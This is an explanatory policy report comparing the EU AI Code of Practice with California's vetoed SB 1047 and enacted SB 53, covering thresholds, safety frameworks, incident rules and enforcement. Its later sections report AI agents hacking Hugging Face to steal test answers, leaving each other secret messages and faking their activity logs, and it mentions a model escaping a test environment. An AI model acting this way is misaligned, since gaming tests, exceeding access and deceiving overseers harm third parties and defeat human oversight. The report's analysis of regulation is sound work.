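No public study from 2026 appears to have measured whether signatories follow the final Code. The closest comparison is from 2025. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reviewed safety frameworks, model cards and other documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the measures in a draft of the safety chapter, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. It states explicitly that this is not a finding of legal compliance, and a passage in a policy also doesn't prove that the company acts on it.

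CSET cites other, less encouraging reviews from before the Code, in which almost no company had defined an acceptable level of risk and fewer than half reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. If those reviews were right, making companies write down their criteria was a considerable change, even if they set those criteria themselves.

Some companies now keep their legal commitments separate from their voluntary ones. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* that explains how the company's practices fit the Code and California's SB 53, and has risk tiers for all four of the Code's specified risks. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise has a compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and describes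 its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

This separation makes it clearer which promises a regulator can hold a company to. It also lets a company weaken its voluntary policy without changing the document it wrote for regulators. Outsiders can compare the published versions, but to check whether a company followed its own criteria for a particular model, they would usually need the full Model Report, which the Code doesn't require the company to give to anyone except the AI Office.

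## California's SB 1047: the vetoed bill on safety before training and release

Under the EU Code, each company decides how much risk is acceptable, but California's SB 1047 would have left the final decision to the courts. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. It would have required developers to prepare for emergencies before training a frontier model, to test the model before using or releasing it, and to hold it back if the risk of a catastrophe was unreasonable. Both houses passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Of the US bills that have reached a governor, it would have turned the most 2023 proposals into legal duties.

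### Which models and harms it covered

The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations costing more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered companies that fine-tuned (further trained) such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that a new model would be covered only if it used roughly ten times as much computation as any model that existed then.

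The cost condition would have mattered more as computing became cheaper. At 10^18 operations per dollar, a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. If the price halved, the same run would cost $50 million and the bill would no longer apply to it, so a developer could use up to 2 × 10^26 operations without any duties. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the computation thresholds every year, but it could not have changed the dollar figures, which would have risen only with inflation. The effective threshold would therefore have tended to rise, whereas Anderljung and colleagues had suggested lowering it over time.

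The bill's term for the harms it aimed to prevent was "critical harm", which meant:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carries out the attacks or gives precise instructions for them;
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it intentionally, recklessly or with gross negligence;
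- other harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill didn't say how many casualties count as "mass", and its damage figure was far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in the May 2023 paper. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsoring organisations, explains that this exclusion would not have covered harm from a model that combined obscure virology papers into a usable weapon design, because an ordinary person couldn't have done the same.

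### What a developer had to do, in order

Before training started, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run, the model and every copy or modified version under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

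SB 1047 also required the developer to write and follow a safety and security protocol, the bill's version of a safety framework. The protocol had to set out a testing procedure, explain how the tests allowed for later changes to the model, such as new tools or the removal of safeguards, and describe when the developer would shut the model down. Its requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. The developer also had to publish a copy, redacted only to protect public safety, trade secrets and other confidential information.

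Before using the model for anything except training it, evaluating it or complying with the law, the developer next had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. A company could not have let its engineers write code with a new model for six months before testing it. The bill would have turned the May 2023 paper's suggestion about internal use into a duty. It was stricter on this point than the February version, which had covered only "commercial, public, or widespread use".

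The bill would have barred a developer from using a model, even internally, or releasing it if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. If the state's Attorney General sued, a court would have decided what was unreasonable, so a company could not have complied simply by setting itself a generous limit. That makes the rule stronger than the one in the EU Code but harder to predict, since developers would have had no earlier cases from which to judge how much risk of a pandemic is reasonable.

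The bill did not mention propensity evaluations, but without studying what its model tended to do, a developer would have had trouble judging whether the model might commit crimes with little supervision.

Once the model was in use, the developer had three continuing duties:

1. From 2026, hire an independent auditor every year for a compliance audit, and publish a redacted version of the report.
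2. Send the Attorney General a statement of compliance within 30 days of first using or releasing the model, and then every year. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign it. The statement had to include the outcome of the risk assessment and describe the testing behind it.
3. Report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. These included theft or escape of the model's weights and a model acting without a user's request, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

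The bill's duty to report incidents did not depend on whether a model had been released. It might therefore have covered an escape from a test environment like the one OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, without the argument about unreleased models that the European Commission now faces.

The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down what those customers were running. It also included protections for whistleblowers and plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

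Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, presented the bill as codifying promises that companies had already made. This fairly describes the duty to test. But the companies had also promised the White House in 2023 that they would do external red-teaming, which the bill did not require. The bill also required them to hold back a dangerous model, which they had not promised to do.

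### The February version

Under the bill as introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a developer first had to determine before training whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a "hazardous capability" or come close to it. A developer that could do so made a "positive safety determination" and avoided most of the other duties. One way to justify this determination was to show that the new model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than another model already known to be safe. The EU Code later adopted a similar idea for its "similarly safe" models.

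A developer that could not make the determination could train the model only with safeguards in place. It also could not start training if there was an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, would use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. Conditions on training are less common in these laws than conditions on release, and the version that passed did not include this one.

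The California Chamber of Commerce complained that developers were in a "perpetual catch-22", because they would have to test a model to determine that it was exempt but couldn't train it until they had made that determination. The bill's text doesn't support the second half of this complaint, since the determination exempted developers from other duties and was not a permit to train. The Assembly committee accepted the complaint anyway, and added a better argument that it made little sense to treat very large models as risky and then exempt some of them before they existed. It removed the exemption in June.

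The committee also explicitly prohibited developers from releasing a dangerous model. The earlier text had told them to "refrain" from doing so, which the committee thought might only mean trying not to. Another important amendment required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The committee insisted that the bill did not create a "state-sponsored licensing regime". That was literally true, because the auditor would be private, but a compulsory certificate before release is close to a licence. Wiener accepted the amendments at the June hearing, according to CalMatters's transcript.

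| | February | June | August, as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models covered | Above 10^26 operations, or similar in performance | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million |
| Exemption for models the developer expects to be harmless | Yes | No | No |
| Standard for the safety protocol | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Outside audit | Where appropriate | Certificate before use or release, from 2028 | Yearly, from 2026 |
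| State body | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division, under a board of five | Government Operations Agency, with a board of nine |
| Fines for breaking safety duties before any harm or imminent danger | Yes | Yes | No |

Wiener announced the last large set of amendments on 15 August. The Legislature last amended the text a week later, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The version that passed kept all the changes Calvin had listed.

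### What the August amendments changed

#### From assurance to care

Earlier versions of the bill required the protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety. In the February version, that meant assurance that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability, or that its safeguards would prevent critical harm. The final version required the developer to take "reasonable care" not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

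If a developer runs the best tests available and the results are inconclusive, it would struggle to justify going ahead under the first standard, because it can't give good grounds for thinking the model is safe. Under the second, it could argue that it had done what a careful company would do. The ban on release would still apply if the remaining risk was unreasonable, but the developer would have a much better defence of its protocol.

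Calvin explains the change by saying that models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. He adds that reasonable care is the most common standard in tort law, which governs compensation for injuries. The final bill listed factors for courts to consider, including how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks and how its protocol compared with its competitors'. That comparison could have excused poor testing if the whole industry tested poorly, although the bill made none of the factors conclusive.

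#### The loss of the new agency

The Frontier Model Division would have accredited auditors, issued safety guidance, received developers' protocols and certifications, and published anonymised incident reports. The February version of the bill would have required developers without a positive safety determination to implement the division's guidance, but by June the bill only required them to consider it.

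Anthropic (2024) asked for changes in a 23 July letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly's Appropriations Committee. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that the company thought the Division's guidance, backed by enforcement before any harm occurred, was too inflexible for such a young field. Calvin says that other stakeholders worried about the cost of a new institution. The amendments abolished the Division and moved three of its tasks to the Government Operations Agency: updating the computation thresholds, issuing guidance and writing binding rules for auditors.

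Under the amended bill, developers would have reported to the Attorney General, whose lawyers may know little about testing AI models. The state would have received the results of risk assessments without an office whose main job was to understand them. But the public would have been able to read redacted protocols and audit reports that developers would have sent only to the Division under the earlier version.

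#### Limits on enforcement before harm

Under the February version, a developer that broke the rules could be fined up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and up to 30% for later violations, even if the violation caused no harm. The August amendments allowed such fines only if the violation caused death, injury, or property loss or damage, or was an imminent threat to public safety. The percentages stayed the same but applied to the cost of the computation alone.

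Under the final bill, a company that spent $200 million on computation for a model, skipped the required risk assessment and released the model would pay no fine as long as the model caused no harm and no imminent danger. If someone then used the model in an attack and a court found that the violation had caused the harm, the fine for a first violation could reach $20 million, and the Attorney General could also seek damages.

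The final text still allowed the Attorney General to seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, before any harm occurred. Calvin notes that under existing law, California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury. A judge might have stopped the release of a visibly dangerous model, but would have been less likely to act against a company that had merely failed to find out whether its model was dangerous.

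This was the change Anthropic wanted most. According to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), the company's letter proposed holding companies responsible for causing catastrophes rather than enforcing rules before harm. Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. Consumer Watchdog complained in *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* that they weakened the bill. Anthropic (2024) then told Newsom that the bill could meaningfully improve the prevention of serious risks, but objected that its auditing rules still allowed some enforcement before harm.

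#### Smaller changes

The amendments removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications, after the California Chamber objected to criminal liability. They dropped a requirement for uniform prices that both startups and larger companies disliked. They also moved the deadline for specifying individual tests from before training to before use or release. Calvin's reason for the later deadline is that developers often can't know in advance which tests they will need. The drawback is that a developer could choose its tests after seeing how the model behaved.

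### Open-weight models

Opponents included Meta, OpenAI, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and most of the business associations that took a position. Supporters included the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, many AI safety groups and the state council of the service employees' union.

Meta's main concern was open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Its Llama 3 had 20 million downloads within about four months of its release in April 2024. The California Chamber objected that developers couldn't build a shutdown switch into a model they had already released openly, and that the person who misuses a model should be liable for the harm.

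The drafters largely met the first objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. The August amendments also clarified that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no duties as a developer. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI still thought the amendments were more about optics than substance and did little for universities and open-source communities.

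The second objection, which was harder to meet, was that the original developer had to consider what other people might do to its model, even though very little training can change a model's behaviour. The Assembly committee noted that GPT-4's training data was about 13 trillion tokens, according to a leak that it warned might be unreliable. OpenAI said that its models begin to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, a 65-millionth of that amount. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against everything that people might do to it below the fine-tuning threshold.

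Under the bill, a company with a dangerous model might have been able to sell access to it, with filters and monitoring, but not to publish its weights. This would have been a real restriction on open-weight developers. It was also close to the bill's purpose, since nobody can recall a model after 20 million downloads, and a safeguard that any user can easily remove does little to reduce the risk.

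Under the final text, a fine-tuned copy was a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which looks like a drafting mistake. Read literally, this excluded a copy retrained for $10,000 to help with weapons. The original developer's testing procedure still had to address such modifications, which would have limited the effect of the gap.

### Costs for startups

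Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken the country's lead in AI. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that the bill would entrench the largest companies, because a newcomer training its own model would have duties that a company building on someone else's model would not.

Supporters replied that the duties applied only to developers that spent more than $100 million on computation for a single model, or more than $10 million on fine-tuning one. A company with that much money can afford a written protocol and a yearly audit. This is a good answer on direct costs but a weaker one on indirect costs, since many startups build on open-weight models from large companies and would have lost something if those companies had stopped publishing them. How much they would have lost depends on how many models a court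 would have found unreasonably risky. The committee estimated that no model available in 2024 was large enough for the bill to apply.

### Rules based on size instead of use

The California Chamber also objected that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk applications. France, Germany and Italy had made the same argument about the EU AI Act. On this view, the law should require less oversight of a model when it is used to summarise emails than when it is used to diagnose patients.

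That works for harms that come from a particular use, such as a wrong diagnosis. It works badly for weapons, because someone building a weapon will not register the project as a high-risk application. Under SB 1047, a model's size determined only who had to do the assessment, while the ban on release depended on the risk.

On 15 August, eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. After the amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the text had improved but still saw substantial problems in its basic approach.

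### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, addressed to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) objected to how the bill worked, but he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also rejected the claim that the state had no role in regulating risks to national security. He said a law for California alone might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing.

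First, he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He described the bill's coverage accurately. Unlike the 2023 US order, the bill had no lower threshold for biological models, and its cost condition would have excluded cheap models however capable they were. The February version had covered models that performed about as well as the largest ones of 2024, but the drafters later removed that clause. However, his objection is a reason to cover more models, and the veto left the large ones uncovered too.

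Newsom's second objection was that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. The bill did ignore these factors, but its duties applied to the model as a whole, so a developer would not have had to assess each basic function separately. His objection is stronger for a very large model that turns out to be harmless, because its developer would still have had to pay for the protocol and the audits. The February version offered such developers an exemption, which the Assembly committee removed after the California Chamber attacked it.

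Newsom also wanted rules that were based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and that could keep pace with the technology. The bill's text mostly contradicts the criticism that it lacked these qualities. It required yearly updates to the computation thresholds in light of technological developments and scientific literature, and yearly guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. That guidance had to be consistent with the work of the US AI Safety Institute, which Newsom gave as an example of the right approach. The best evidence for his criticism is the bill's fixed dollar threshold, which he did not mention.

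Senator Scott Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to cause the harms covered by the bill and that large models could make this easier. His office published a statement in which Calvin called the veto a dangerous gamble with public safety. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, noted strong resistance to the bill from Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. In his veto message, Newsom stressed that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but the message does not show how much Silicon Valley's opposition influenced him.

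After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a different framework. In 2025, Wiener introduced SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called "much narrower than its predecessor". MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) reported that the new bill dropped SB 1047's liability for harms.

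## California's SB 53: publishing a safety framework and following it

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and the law took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and tell the truth about how they manage the most severe risks. Several companies had already made promises like this voluntarily, and SB 53 makes it illegal to break them. Each company still chooses what to promise, because the law doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much.

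### The expert report behind the law

The group that Newsom convened after the veto published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Markus Anderljung and Yoshua Bengio, who both helped write the May 2023 paper, reviewed a draft. The report takes no position on any particular bill.

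The report's main principle is "trust but verify". Companies know the most about their own models, so policy should use their expertise and require them to publish information about their systems, but also provide independent ways to check what they say. To make those checks possible, the report recommends third-party evaluations, legal protection for the evaluators, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the report's comparison with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and hid it.

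Three weeks later, Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around these ideas. The bill had previously dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, cites the "trust, but verify" approach as the basis for the expanded bill.

SB 53 adopted the trust part of the report's "trust but verify" approach more fully than the verification part. Its opening findings copy several of the report's principles almost word for word, but omit some references to verification. Bommasani and colleagues list whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as "key instruments to increase transparency". The Legislature copied that sentence without third-party evaluations. It also cut the reference to a trust-but-verify approach from a sentence on the benefits of transparency.

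### Which developers and risks the law covers

SB 53 as enacted (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies, although neither stage would reach the threshold alone.

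SB 53 places nearly all the duties that concern testing on "large frontier developers", defined as developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if there is a foreseeable and material chance of a single incident in which a frontier model plays a material part and which kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

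- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition covers helping a person build a weapon but apparently not helping a person hack a power grid, because the person is supervising the attack. The EU Code's definition of cyber offence has no such limit.

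### What the framework must contain

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, the law's term for a safety framework. It has to describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

1. using national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
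3. applying safeguards based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering;
8. identifying and responding to serious incidents;
9. making sure that the company carries all this out;
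10. managing catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

SB 53 comes closest to requiring dangerous capability evaluations in the second item. Like SB 1047, the law doesn't mention propensity evaluations, though the tenth item is hard to address without them.

SB 53 does not set a release condition either. A company can release a model that poses a severe risk if its framework allows that. But if the framework says the company will hold back any model above a certain threshold, releasing one anyway is a violation, and the state can sue.

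A company can also change the framework it has promised to follow. It must review the framework every year, and must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of any material change. Read literally, this rule lets a company relax a threshold, release a model and tell the public about the change a few weeks later.

### What developers publish at release

All frontier developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. For smaller developers, the report covers only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, the languages it supports and a way to contact the company.

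Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. They can put this in the model card they would probably publish anyway. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Developers may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

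### Reporting on internal use

The transparency report is required only when a developer releases a model, so it doesn't cover a model that only the developer's own staff use. For those models, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and tells the office about.

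SB 53 requires companies to regularly tell officials what they conclude about models the public can't see. This is an advance on the 2023 US order, whose reporting rule never became final.

However, companies only have to send a summary of "any" assessment they do. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns that this kind of reporting duty rewards a company for assessing its models less rigorously, or not at all, unless the law also sets a minimum standard for the assessment. SB 53 sets no such standard. Skipping assessments altogether would be risky, because the company's framework has to describe how it assesses internal use and the company has to follow it, but doing them superficially would not be.

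SB 53 also limits what officials can do with the summaries. It exempts them from public records requests and restricts access to staff with a specific need to know. It expressly lets the state share incident and whistleblower reports with the Legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision doesn't include internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena criticise restrictions like this because evidence of a threat to national security may first appear in assessments of unreleased models.

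### Incidents, whistleblowers and false statements

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law counts four kinds of event:

- someone accesses, alters or steals model weights, and this leads to death or injury;
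- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights and nobody had yet been harmed, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft.

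Developers also can't retaliate against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) objects in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. "Illusion" goes a little far, because SB 53 preserves an older California law that protects any employee who reports a violation. But neither law protects an engineer outside the safety team who reports a danger that breaks no law.

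SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it, and bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. The law makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception doesn't apply to the separate duty to follow the framework, so a company that misreads its own framework in good faith can still break the law.

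Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as "large", whereas the EU can fine a company 3% of its turnover. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that publishes nothing breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

### What the bill lost in the summer of 2025

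The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection strengthened the bill in July. When the bill returned in September, most of the changes made since July had weakened it.

| | July 2025, with the committee's amendments | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties for a catastrophic risk | More than 100 people | More than 50 people |
| "Dangerous capability" | A defined term | No longer used |
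| Description of testing | Testing procedures "in specific detail" | How the developer approaches capability thresholds |
| Reproducibility | How far outsiders could reproduce the assessments | No equivalent |
| Assessments at release | Results, with details of outsiders' access and any limits on it | Summaries, with the extent of outsiders' involvement |
| Releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk | The developer explains its reasoning | No equivalent |
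| Internal-use assessments | The developer publishes them | The state gets confidential summaries |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue of a large developer | Above $100 million | Above $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The audit duty stayed in the bill for less than two months. The committee added it in July to implement the expert report's advice on third-party assessment, and set the start date at 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. Auditors would have checked whether developers complied with their own protocols. The bill summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) suggest that legislators removed the duty in the version immediately before the 5 September one. The committee's September analysis says that legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. California returned to the subject of auditors in separate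 laws in 2026.

The July draft defined a "dangerous capability" as a model's capacity to give expert-level help with weapons, "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, commit serious crimes with limited human intervention, or evade control. Legislators later dropped the term and moved its contents into the definition of catastrophic risk, where they removed "assist in" and changed "limited" human intervention to no meaningful oversight. They kept capability testing in the second item of the framework, which the committee had also added in July.

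The changes to the incident reporting rules proved important within a year. The July draft counted any theft of model weights as an incident, along with any loss of control that damaged property or cost somebody money. The final law counts either one only if it causes death or injury.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic supported the bill, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted amendments. According to FPF's *California's SB 53*, the final version also removed the Attorney General's power to update the law's definitions by regulation. California's Department of Technology will instead recommend changes each year, and only the Legislature can make them.

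### Could a developer comply while testing very little?

A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less could comply with SB 53 without testing for dangerous capabilities, because its transparency report doesn't have to cover such tests.

SB 53 requires a large developer to do some assessment. It defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, so a document that described no assessment would probably not qualify. But the law sets no minimum for the number, difficulty or quality of the tests. It also doesn't require an assessment to involve testing the model, so staff might simply compare it on paper with earlier ones. According to the committee's September analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for what developers disclose.

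A company can probably comply with SB 53 while doing very little testing. Suppose a company with revenue of $2 billion publishes a framework saying that two employees will give the model a public biology quiz and a short set of hacking exercises before each release. If the model scores above 90% on either, the company will add filters. No outsiders take part. The model scores 70% on both, and the company publishes the scores and releases it. Every quarter, the company sends the state a summary of an equally limited review of internal use. This would probably satisfy the law, but the company would have broken it by skipping the hacking exercises or announcing that extensive testing had found no danger.

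If a competitor's framework promises six weeks of testing by outside experts and the competitor stops after four, it has broken the law, even though it tested its model far more thoroughly than the first developer, which complied.

A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to promise little. However, journalists and rivals can read a published framework, and a company that weakens its framework has to justify the change in public. A company that sells its model in Europe must also meet Article 55, which does require state-of-the-art evaluation. But a developer that has no European business and is willing to look careless would have very little reason under SB 53 to test more.

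### The first alleged violation

The first public accusation came about five weeks after the law took effect and was about the meaning of a company's own framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. At that level, OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released the model without them.

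OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had used proxy tests and its own experts' judgement to conclude that the model lacked this autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

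Calvin's criticism has some force, since a company that thinks its framework is unclear can rewrite it before a release. But the case also shows a difficulty with this kind of law, because a court would have to interpret a promise OpenAI wrote before deciding whether OpenAI had kept it. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called a violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires little more than a voluntary plan and honesty about it.

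OpenAI now has a separate Frontier Governance Framework for legal purposes, so anyone making a similar accusation today would probably have to show that the company violated that framework, not just its voluntary one.

### The Hugging Face hack

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face hack in July 2026 was the first major test of the law's incident rules. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

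Three of the four kinds of incident require harm that did not occur here. Arnold and Llerena examined the fourth, deception, soon after the disclosure. They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, though nobody outside the company yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, so the exception for tests designed to bring out deception arguably did not apply. They found it hardest to show that the incident demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, because it caused limited financial loss and no injuries.

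Later evidence strengthens the case for deception. Mission Local says an independent investigation by METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. A reasonable argument can also be made for catastrophic risk, since a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is one of the three kinds of conduct in the law's definition. Snow's reading is defensible, but a developer shouldn't need to settle such difficult questions before telling the state that its models have hacked another company. The July draft would have made it much easier to require a report, because it covered a loss of control that damaged property or cost somebody money.

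The audit that legislators dropped would not have helped in 2026, because it would have started only in 2030. Outsiders did investigate, but on terms that OpenAI accepted. They could examine only 18 days of activity, although the company had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. The company had fought the law in 2025. Its proposal is narrow. Developers would monitor for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover another attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it would not set a minimum for testing.

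### What the Attorney General did

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the hack in August. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced at the end of September that he had demanded information from OpenAI and that his office was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. He sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI's lack of safeguards led to the hack. SB 53 itself prescribes no safeguards, so such a claim has to rest on what a company promised in its framework or on some other law.

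As of early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 appears to be public. It is also hard to tell how well companies are complying. OpenAI and Anthropic have published frameworks written for the law, but Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that examined the bill, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

The advocacy group ARI predicted this problem in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), which objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Events in the law's first year mostly support this objection. A watchdog made the accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex, and the public learned of the July hack from Hugging Face and OpenAI.

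### The Carnegie report

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published on 10 November, is more favourable. It argues that SB 53 can ease the trade-off between legislating too early and too late by producing evidence for later laws. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, also helped write the 2025 California report, and Cuéllar contributed to both, so the assessment comes partly from people who designed the approach.

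The text of SB 53 only partly supports the report's description, which also says the approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. The Office of Emergency Services can receive and review reports, but the law doesn't let it test a model or demand the full results behind a summary. The Attorney General can investigate, usually after something has gone wrong.

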